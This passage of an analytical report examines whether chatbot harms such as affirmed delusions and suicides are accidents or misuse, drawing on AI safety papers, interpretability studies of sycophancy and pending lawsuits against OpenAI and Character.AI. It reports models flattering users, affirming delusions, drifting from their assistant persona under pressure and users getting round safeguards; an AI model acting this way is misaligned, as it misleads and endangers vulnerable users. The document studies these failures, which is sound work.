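2. The developer did not intend its chatbot to affirm delusions or deepen despair.
3. No user set out to cause harm, so this is not misuse.
4. These harms are therefore accidents.

The third premise is true by definition of every harm in the class. The first two are less certain because they concern the chatbot's behavior, and a developer can intend the behavior without intending the harm. Character.AI presumably wanted a Character playing Daenerys to write like a distant lover, but nobody claims it wanted a boy to die. If only the harm was unintended, the argument requires a definition of accident based on results.

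### A definition that includes bad objectives

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI ...". It also describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had some objective in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes the 2016 wording as typical of how the field describes itself.

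Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design process went wrong, using an imaginary cleaning robot as their example. Each kind of error probably has a counterpart in chatbots.

- The designer chooses the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera. A chatbot that earns reward for pleasing people may flatter them.
- The designer knows what a good result is but can't afford to check for it often. The robot can't ask the staff about every object before throwing it out. A developer can't ask a psychiatrist about every reply, or ask each user a month later whether the reply was good for them.
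- The objective is right but the training data are too limited. A robot that learned to clean offices may be dangerous in a factory. A chatbot whose training consisted mostly of short exchanges may behave badly after 300 hours with one person.

A harm can still be an accident when the chatbot did only what its developer had trained it to do. According to Amodei and colleagues, the first kind of error, a wrong objective, leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning".

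"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that systems which only output a recommendation to a person usually have limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that control industrial processes. It was not written with companion chatbots in mind. If the accounts of delusional spirals are even roughly right, a chatbot's words alone can do more harm than this suggests.

### What failed

Calling these harms accidents prompts people to look for what failed, and they disagree about what that was. The chatbot may have malfunctioned, or the developer may have specified the wrong behavior. The product may also have been fine for nearly everyone but harmful to a particular user, as a peanut bar is to someone with an allergy.

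Some evidence supports the first possibility. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a way to use a model's internal activity to measure how closely it is keeping to its default character as a helpful assistant. In one example, a user pressed Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, about whether it was conscious. As the user kept objecting to its cautious answers, the measurement fell. The model then called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even though the user had mentioned that relatives were worried. When the researchers reran the conversation and kept the measurement from falling too far, the model hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behavior.

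The model had a safer character and drifted away from it, which looks like a malfunction. But this was a single conversation with a single model, and the user only kept arguing. If a model fails under such ordinary use, the design may be at fault, as it would be for brakes that work in town but fade on every long hill.

The evidence for a wrong specification is broader. Clinicians who treat psychosis learn to acknowledge a patient's distress without agreeing with the delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) suggests that some models handle delusions badly because their training data never rewarded that distinction. OpenAI said that user ratings had probably pushed its sycophantic GPT-4o update toward agreement, which also suggests that the objective was at fault. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, a rater noted that GPT-5 "redirected the user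 and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". A reply like that looks more like a compromise between two things the developer had rewarded than a breakdown, though the rater's note can't prove it.

Models also differ widely in how often they credit users or their ideas with grand significance. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured rates of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45.1% for GPT-4o, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.7% for GPT-5.4. Differences this large between products that do much the same job suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal.

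The harm depends partly on the user, because the same praise can amuse one person and confirm another's mania. But the fault can't lie entirely in users' illnesses, since simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that a sycophantic chatbot can make even a perfectly rational user certain of something false. A company that offers its chatbot to everybody also knows that some of its customers will be ill. A peanut bar carries a label, and people with the allergy usually know they have it, whereas many people with delusions don't know that they have them.

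A wrong specification therefore explains more of these cases than the other two possibilities do. Cases caused by a wrong specification are accidents under the 2016 definition if the developer did not expect the harm.

### Mistake or misalignment

The closest category to "accident" in Google DeepMind's scheme, which doesn't use that word, is the "mistake". Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that took a joke seriously and advised people to put glue on pizza. The chatbot cases do not clearly meet two of the conditions in the definition of a mistake, that the outputs form a short sequence and that the system did not know they would cause harm.

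Shah and colleagues want the sequence to be short enough that the surrounding circumstances stay roughly constant, but in a delusional spiral they change. A man may stop sleeping, quarrel with his wife and lose his job between the first reply and the last, so the same sentence reaches him in a very different state. It is also hard to tell which reply did the damage. For *DistressBench*, a set of simulated crisis conversations written by clinicians, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to label the safety of individual replies, but the labels were too unreliable to use. If clinicians can't agree on where a short conversation went wrong, nobody is likely to find the decisive reply among several thousand.

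Shah and colleagues classify harms as structural risks if they build up slowly enough that people have time to counteract them. But a structural risk is one that fixing a single system would not have prevented, and a less sycophantic model might well have prevented some of the spirals.

The second condition depends on what it means for a model to "know" something. Shah and colleagues ask whether the cause of a harmful output lies in the system and its training or in the outside world. If it lies in the system or its training, they count the result as misalignment, even if the model couldn't put that cause into words. If an AI system jokes about death to someone at a funeral because it had no information about the funeral, they count the joke as a mistake instead.

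Shah and colleagues list sycophancy as an example of misalignment. In an experiment they cite, a model's assessment of an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. They suggest that raters had rewarded agreement during training and that some part of the model may detect what the user thinks and adjust the answer. They therefore treat a wrong objective as a cause of misalignment, while Amodei and colleagues count it as a cause of accidents. The two groups would classify a sycophantic reply differently, but both would look for the fault in the model's training.

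Some harmful replies would still be mistakes. Suppose a woman who is manic and has not slept for four days asks a chatbot what it thinks of her business plan, without mentioning the lack of sleep. The plan is decent, and the chatbot's warm praise feeds her mania. The chatbot had no way of detecting that she hadn't slept. Allan Brooks, by contrast, kept asking ChatGPT for reassurance, so the conversation contained evidence of his doubts.

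### Evidence about what a model "knew"

Researchers can test whether a model has information about a user's condition and whether it uses that information. One method is to ask it. Aquilina and colleagues simulated 16-turn conversations in which an invented user became more distressed and by the end was thinking of harming himself or others. Each conversation had two versions, one with a delusion and one without. When the researchers told six models to assess the user before replying, the models rated the distress as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns with a delusion and at least 93% of those without.

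Some of the models detected the distress but did little to address it. In ordinary replies during the last phase, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, referred the user to help in 37.2% of turns without a delusion but in only 8.3% of turns with one. Two proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for the four open models.

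In a further experiment with the four open models, the researchers gave each model its own assessment of the user's distress before it wrote the reply. Without a delusion, this cut the odds of a more harmful reply to about a third (an odds ratio of 0.36). With a delusion, the benefit disappeared (a combined odds ratio of 0.36 × 2.69, or about 0.97). A lack of information about the user's distress can't explain that failure, because the assessment was in the model's input.

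But detecting distress is different from detecting delusions. When Aquilina and colleagues asked the models about delusions, OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the turns that contained one, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns that had none. OLMo's failures may therefore be partly mistakes and partly misalignment. The users were also simulated, and a model that gives the right answer when asked may not use that information otherwise.

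Rein and colleagues avoid this last problem by looking for signs of recognition in the reply itself. They tested 25 models, and in 35.3% of the conversations where a model's reply met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, the reply left out at least one step toward help that the clinicians had specified. Most of those conversations still offered some route to human help, but 5.5% of them offered none. Leaving out a phone number is a much smaller failure than endorsing a delusion, but it shows again that a model can recognize a problem and still not act on it properly.

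Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a simple program trained to predict something from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) set up short exchanges in which a user objected after an assistant had corrected a false claim or declined to take sides. They trained probes to tell from the activations whether the model then gave in. Given one reply that gave in and one that didn't, the probes ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time. Changing the activations directly also changed how often the models gave in, which is evidence that the pattern in the activations helps produce the behavior.

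But their probes read the activations at the end of each reply, so they may partly detect the wording of a reply that already gives in to the user. In one of the two models, a probe that worked well for facts did much worse for opinions. Researchers therefore can't assume that a probe built for one model or one kind of sycophancy will work for another.

Transcripts may not be enough to distinguish the possibilities. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy that look similar in text. A program that saw only the text identified the kind correctly 57.8% of the time, while the model's activations separated all three perfectly. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) also reports that activations in one Llama model showed it leaning toward the user's wrong answer when its wording did not.

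To test whether a particular chatbot "knew" that a user was delusional or in danger, researchers would need the original model and conversation, and normally only the developer has both. They could look for that information in the model's activations just before a harmful reply, then alter it and see whether the reply changes. Even a clear result would show only that the information was present in the model and affected the reply, not that the model understood what was happening to the user.

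Whether these harms are accidents would still affect the remedy. Shah and colleagues think that making systems more capable is a large part of reducing mistakes, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. Greater capability won't help if the model already detects the danger but its training favors agreement. The developer would then have to change what the training rewards.

### Whether "accident" excuses the developer

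David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks people should stop sorting risks into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable when it was an obvious risk that people had "not taken seriously enough". In his view, neither good intentions nor failing to predict the exact form of a failure is an excuse. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, when most people who build dangerous technology are only somewhat selfish and willing to trade some risk for a large personal benefit. Krueger was writing about human extinction, but his description of these people also fits a company that puts engagement ahead of its users' health.

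Rohin Shah, later the DeepMind scheme's first author, disagreed in the comments. When a company releases a product, he wrote, calling a failure an accident makes people ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody in particular had done wrong. He accepted Krueger's point for situations that don't involve releasing a product.

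Krueger called this "a good point" but saw a drawback. If people blame the developer for an accident, they may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Others in the discussion agreed with Shah about the meaning of "accident". Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into a shop. Nobody would think he was blameless. Rob Bensinger warned that replacing "accident" with "recklessness" could backfire, because an engineer who doesn't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for someone else.

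Official investigations support Shah, since investigators can treat an event as an accident and still blame a company for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Managers could check recordings of operators' behavior but rarely did, and the investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

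But Raji and Dobbe also give Krueger some support. They argue that defining accidents by the designer's intent focuses attention on the developer's control over the system and assumes the designer's goodwill. They would also count the effects on other people who had no say in the design.

Krueger's worry about how people use the word "accident" is also justified. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as failures that happen despite developers "having good intentions and following reasonable safety practices". A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* ranks legal attitudes from intent down through recklessness and negligence, and reserves "accident" for cases where nobody could have been expected to know. On either definition, calling a chatbot harm an accident implies that the developer was not at fault, before anyone has examined what the developer did.

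In the broad sense, an accident is a harmful result that the developer neither intended nor expected, even if the developer was careless. In the narrow sense, the developer must also have taken reasonable care. Shah's reply succeeds for the broad sense, but a company that calls a death "a tragic accident" probably hopes the public will understand the word in the narrow sense.

### Normal accidents and very large numbers

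The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents even if everyone is competent. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In such a plant, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, which he called interactive complexity, and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in, which he called tight coupling. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

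Chatbots fit the first half of Perrow's theory, because their parts can interact in ways that no test of a single part would reveal. The changes combined in the GPT-4o update did this, and a user's mood, the conversation history and stored notes from earlier chats can too. Chatbots fit the second half badly, because a spiral usually takes days or weeks, which leaves time for a relative, a doctor or the company to intervene, if any of them is watching. The theory therefore gives a developer only a weak excuse.

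The number of users is a simpler reason to expect harm, and it doesn't depend on complexity. With hundreds of millions of users, somebody will almost certainly be harmed even if the risk to each one is far smaller than the one in a million imagined earlier.

This makes it harder to call the harm "unexpected", the word used in the 2016 definition. Nobody could have predicted that this particular man would come to harm in March, but a developer that knew the rate could have predicted roughly how many people would. Airlines also know that planes will occasionally crash, and people still call the crashes accidents. But investigators study each crash to make the next one less likely. A developer that knows the rate and does nothing to lower it has much less reason to call the harms accidents, even in the broad sense.

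### Which of the six test cases are accidents

| Case | Broad sense | Narrow sense | In Shah and colleagues' terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watched man | Yes | Not for a chatbot released today | Misalignment |
| The invitation | Yes | Only if nothing in the chat revealed her despair | Mistake or misalignment |
| The novel | Yes, for the developer | Yes, if its safeguards were reasonable | Neither, if his aim was firm |
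| The swollen leg | Yes | Yes, if it had tested medical answers properly | Mistake |
| The retained feature | No, once the developer knows | No | Neither |
| The attack | Yes, for the developer | Not for a chatbot released today | Misalignment |

The swollen leg case is the clearest accident of the six, although it falls outside the class. The harm came directly from one wrong answer, which the chatbot gave because it lacked ability or information. The case of the watched man is an accident only in the broad sense. He stated his fear in his message, and since 2025 a developer can hardly claim to be surprised that a chatbot agrees with such fears. If the developer released the chatbot without testing for this, it was at least negligent.

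Whether the invitation was an accident depends on what the woman had written earlier. If she had kept to the love story, the chatbot's "come and join me" resembles the joke at the funeral. If she had written about wanting to die, the chatbot had that information and stayed in character anyway. A developer that had read about Sewell Setzer would also have had good reason to test for this kind of line.

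The novel shows a gap in the 2016 definition, which mentions the designer's aims but not the user's. Read literally, the definition counts the man's injury as an accident even if he planned it, because the developer neither intended nor expected it. The attack may also be an accident from the developer's point of view, but the man who injured his colleague meant to hurt him.

Harm from the retained feature stops being an accident once the developer learns what the feature does. As Krueger put it in the forum discussion, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Only users who became dependent before then suffered an accident in the broad sense, although the feature may have affected later users in exactly the same way.

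## Whether these harms are misuse

A company accused of harming a user may prefer the word "misuse" to "accident", since it moves attention from the product to the user. OpenAI's lawyers used the word about Adam Raine in November 2025. "Misuse" can mean using a product with the intent to harm someone, or using it for something its developer says it was not meant for. Few of these users did the first, but many did the second.

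### Two meanings of misuse

In writing on AI risk, misuse usually means that a user, like the hacker in Shah and colleagues' example, deliberately uses an AI to cause harm that the developer wants to prevent. This can be called adversarial misuse.

Product lawyers and engineers also use "misuse" for any use outside the maker's intended purpose, which can be called off-purpose use. Someone who stands on a chair to change a light bulb misuses it in this sense without meaning any harm. Chair makers know that people do this, so lawyers call it foreseeable misuse and generally expect the maker to design for it. They expect much less if someone uses the chair to prop up a car.

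A person can commit either kind of misuse without the other. A man who asks an assistant for a polite letter so that he can swindle his aunt is an adversary, even though he is using the assistant for its ordinary purpose. A girl who tells a homework helper about her grief is using it for something other than its purpose without being an adversary.

| Test case | Adversarial misuse? | Off-purpose use? |
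|---|---|---|
| The watched man | No | Arguably, if he relies on the chatbot to judge whether his fear is real |
| The invitation | No | No, because romance is what the product is for |
| The novel | Only if his aim was firm, and then only against himself | Yes |
| The swollen leg | No | Yes if the terms exclude medical advice, doubtful if the advertising invites it |
| The retained feature | No | No |
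| The attack | Not in the conversation itself | Arguably, for the same reason as the watched man |

The case of the novel comes closest to adversarial misuse. If the man's aim was firm, his behavior fits Shah and colleagues' definition almost exactly, since he instructs the system in a way he expects to cause harm and deceives it to get around the developer's wishes. But he is the only person in danger. A developer that treats him purely as an adversary will refuse the request, perhaps close his account, and consider the problem solved, even though he is still alone and wants to die.

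The attacker meant to hurt his colleague, but he didn't use the chatbot to do it. He asked it whether a belief was true. If he had asked for help planning the assault, that would clearly have been adversarial misuse.

The last column depends on who decides the chatbot's purpose. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for any task that can be done through text, and it is hard to think of a conversation outside that description unless the terms of use narrow it. The developer of a romantic companion has an even weaker case for claiming misuse, because a lonely user who falls in love with the character is using the product as it was sold.

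### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its answer, filed on November 25, the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors that began several years before he first used it.

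Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, citing NBC News, quotes OpenAI's answer, which attributes the death, to the extent it had any "cause", at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms. Those terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and the company's policies forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures.

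There is a serious argument for OpenAI's position. The company serves hundreds of millions of people and can't supervise each of them. It told users what they must not do, trained the model to refuse some requests, and instructed it to refer people in crisis to human help. The company might say that if a user carries on after more than 100 such referrals, it has done about as much as a product can do, and it should not be liable for harm to everyone who is determined to ignore them. Raine's history of suicidal thoughts also matters, because nobody can say with confidence what would have happened to him without ChatGPT.

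OpenAI is making several claims with these adjectives. "Unauthorized" refers to permission, "unintended" to the product's purpose, and "unforeseeable" to what the company could have predicted. The last probably matters most in court, because California's standard jury instructions treat misuse as a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should be considered the sole cause of the harm. Lesser fault by the user may reduce the damages but doesn't defeat the claim.

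None of the adjectives implies that Raine wanted to hurt anyone else, so OpenAI was not claiming adversarial misuse in the ordinary sense. The passage also may not express the company's considered view of him. Defence lawyers list every argument they might want later, often in the alternative, because they can lose the right to raise one they left out.

### Whether the product invited the use

In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objects that OpenAI blames Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If the complaint is accurate, his objection is largely right about the first months, when the chatbot offered to explore Raine's feelings further. OpenAI also instructed the model to stay in conversations about suicide, so it can't easily call those conversations improper use.

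Other features can also work as invitations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was on by default and that OpenAI advertised it as making the chatbot "more helpful as you chat". In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over her conversations with Gemini. Their lawyers, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*, say she never looked for the chatbot and that it appeared in a Google search one day. They allege that by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Google replied that it had built its crisis-line protections into its AI search features.

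Edelson's objection is weaker for the last part of Raine's history than for the first, because inviting a user to confide is different from inviting him to seek dangerous information. Raine's parents answer that the chatbot supplied such information and encouraged secrecy, in which case its conduct would partly explain his. Only the full record could show whether Raine or the chatbot was leading the conversation at that stage.

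### Whether OpenAI could foresee it

OpenAI's instructions about suicide date from May 2024, months before Raine opened his first chat, so the company foresaw such conversations. Less than a month before it filed its answer, it also published estimates of how many users were in distress. Those estimates came after Raine's death and can't prove what the company knew while he was alive, but they make it hard to call this general kind of use unforeseeable.

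The company's lawyers could say that they meant only this boy's particular way of getting past the safeguards. But product law doesn't usually require a maker to foresee the exact sequence of events, and people used pretexts to ask for forbidden things long before chatbots existed. The 100 referrals suggest that the safeguards were partly working, but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger in one user's messages while the conversations continued.

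A suit from October 2026 concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February after coming off her medication on a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly drew up. Her parents' lawyers argue foresight by comparing two rules in OpenAI's published guide to model behavior, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers infer that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". That doesn't necessarily follow, since a program can recognize a copied song lyric more easily than a dangerous medical plan. Still, the comparison makes it harder to argue that a firm limit was impossible. The allegations are unproven, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that Wan had used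 a model the company has since discontinued.

### What terms of service can show

Breaking a company's terms of service doesn't show what a user intended. The terms only set out what the company permits, and a teenager can break them without knowing they exist. If Raine used ChatGPT without a parent's permission, he broke a rule, but so does a boy who asks it about Spanish verbs without permission. Nobody can tell from the breach whether Raine wanted to die, hoped someone would stop him, or hadn't made up his mind.

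Florida's lawyers also argue that the terms are hardly an agreement. In their complaint, they call the terms "take-it-or-leave-it" and say that users can start talking to ChatGPT without an account, before they or their parents have seen any terms. They also say that children can enter a false date of birth. If those allegations are right, the age rule did little to keep children from using ChatGPT.

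A ban on getting round safeguards has a similar weakness. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that several states cite how easily users can evade some of OpenAI's safeguards as evidence against the company. OpenAI holds the evasion against the user. Both can be partly right, but only OpenAI could have tested and strengthened the safeguards beforehand.

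Terms of use have some value as evidence. An adult who read a clear warning, understood it and lied to the chatbot to get past it bears some responsibility for the result, and a court could reduce damages for that reason. The argument for holding the user responsible is weakest when the user is a child, or has an illness that prevents them from recognizing that the warning applies to them.

### Foreseeable misuse in the EU's AI Act

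Article 3 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has a term for the use that OpenAI says it did not foresee. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. The definition does not require the user to have a bad motive. The same article bases the intended purpose on the provider's instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales statements, so if a company's advertisements describe a broader purpose than its terms do, both count.

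Florida alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT to help manage their healthcare. If a company advertised a chatbot that way in Europe, a patient who asked it about her swollen leg would arguably be using it for its intended purpose, whatever its terms of use said about seeing a doctor.

The Act's definition is a good one, but most chatbot developers do not have to apply it. The Act uses it mainly to require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants, to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. General assistants and companion chatbots usually fall outside that group.

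Article 5 is broader because it bans certain practices whatever the type of system. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply when the practice has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because of the words "or the effect", the bans can apply even if a regulator doesn't prove that anyone intended the harm, as the Act's preamble confirms.

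The bans don't automatically cover these harms, however. The first ban requires a technique that is "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive, and a developer can say that it never chose to make its model flatter people. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission partly answers this argument by accepting that a system may pick up manipulative techniques nobody intended, for example because human ratings rewarded them during training. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which will ultimately decide what the bans cover.

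The feature the company kept probably fits Article 5 best, especially if most of the users who can't stop are children. The case of the man who feared he was being watched is harder to fit. His illness may count as a disability, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot "exploited" it by agreeing with his fear, and didn't just answer him badly. Loneliness alone may not be one of the listed vulnerabilities. Even a successful case would lead to a fine on the company, not compensation for the person harmed.

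### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets rules on compensation that member states must apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Under the new directive, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet.

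The Directive covers medically recognized damage to psychological health as well as death and bodily injury. A diagnosed psychosis or major depression could qualify, but weeks of misery without a recognized condition probably would not. This matters for delusional spirals because many people who have been through one report lost jobs and broken marriages but no physical injury.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must take into account its reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble extends to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, including the predictable behavior of children. They must also consider the needs of the group the product is meant for and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A company could not avoid liability with a disclaimer in its terms, because the Directive forbids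 excluding liability by contract. It could still ask a court to reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so it could make a weaker version of the argument about Raine's conduct.

Claimants may gain most from the rules on proof. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Such a presumption would help establish what the model did and why, but it wouldn't remove the harder question of whether the user would have fallen ill anyway.

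According to the Directive's preamble, information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A developer may argue that a chatbot's reply is also information, so only the software producing it can be defective. Claimants will answer that sycophancy is a property of the software. No court has decided a chatbot case under the new rules, and none of the American deaths fall under them.

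### The Garcia order of May 2025

American judges have faced the same question about products and words, and the first important answer came in Megan Garcia's case. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects chatbots. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed.

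The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's complaints concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of a reliable age check, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. A court can therefore consider whether the company should have built the app differently without deciding whether a chatbot playing a fictional queen was allowed to say "come home". In practice, design and content are hard to separate, because a missing age check is harmful only through the conversations it lets a child have.

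Conway's ruling on speech was narrower than many headlines suggested. Legal Newsline quotes her as writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. But she said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses that qualifier. Conway also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The commentary treats this as strange, since the company was not the listener and, on its own account, was not clearly the publisher either. A report republished by Middle Tennessee State University says Garcia could also pursue Google for its alleged part in developing the technology.

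The judge dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The main surviving claims, strict product liability and negligence, did not require Garcia to prove that anyone meant to hurt her son. They suit harms that nobody intended because they depend on whether the product was safe enough and whether the company was careful enough.

Conway refused in July 2025 to send the case to an appeals court early, according to the National Law Review. Settlements followed in January 2026. Associated Press' *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that judges still had to approve them, and Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit* reports that an order of January 7 confirmed the dismissal of Garcia's case. No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges may find the order persuasive but need not follow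 it.

### The suits still pending

By early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for harm of this kind. Most of the suits that might lead to such a finding are against OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 of them, including the Raines', as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026)). A motion behind that order described eight of the cases (summarized in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Only two of the eight involve minors, so theալleged harms are not mainly a problem of teenagers.

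Four of the suits rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and one of those also alleges manslaughter. Lawyers can use a breach of a criminal law as evidence of negligence, which may be the main reason the suits allege a breach. Read literally, though, the claim is that the help was deliberate. If a court agreed, and took "deliberate" to mean that the company intended the death, the harm would no longer count as one that neither side intended.

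| Claim | What the plaintiff must show about the company | What the user's misuse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Its design was defective, whatever anyone intended | Defeat the claim if unforeseeable and the sole cause, otherwise perhaps reduce damages |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care | Perhaps reduce damages |
| Deceptive or unfair practices | It misled consumers or treated them unfairly | Little, because the claim concerns the company's statements and conduct |
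| Deliberate aid to suicide | It deliberately aided or encouraged the death | Little, because the claim already assumes that the person took his own life |

Several newer cases resemble the six test cases. A California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). His account resembles the case of the watched man. Bowen Wan's case resembles that of the swollen leg, except that the chatbot allegedly praised her for refusing a blood test, which is more like going along with a user than making a medical error.

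In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT worsened his mental health crisis. In April 2026, a federal judge let one of them continue alongside a similar case in state court (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026)). He ruled on whether the two cases overlapped too much, not on whether OpenAI was at fault.

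In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports allegations that he had no history of mental illness and that the chatbot, unprompted, drew him into conversations that presented death as a kind of freedom. If the logs show that the chatbot did this unprompted, his case would be harder than Raine's to describe as any kind of misuse. It might also fall partly outside the class, which covers replies that followed the user's lead.

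State governments rely mostly on consumer protection law. Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It accuses them of negligence and of deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices, and says the harm was foreseeable. Florida's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is "willful" if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. That standard is much lower than purpose and nearer to negligence, in the Model Penal Code's terms. One test of unfairness is whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury, so a defendant might still raise users' own conduct.

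On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not independent assessments of the evidence. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its product was safe when it was harmful. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as signs that the company was trying to make users dependent. They want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with penalties, damages and the profits from young users who were harmed (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)). Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The Post Newspaper's *Attorney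 General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Texas announced its own suit later that month.

These suits largely avoid the dispute about misuse. If a company told parents that a product was safe for teenagers, the court can consider whether that was true without deciding what any one teenager meant to do. However, the suits may do little to establish causation, because a finding that an advertisement was misleading would not show that a chatbot made anybody ill.

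### When the user really is an adversary

OpenAI is also fighting suits over mass shootings, where a misuse defence concerns a user who did mean harm. Families of victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. The company denies responsibility for crimes committed with the help of accurate information and disputes that ChatGPT is a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

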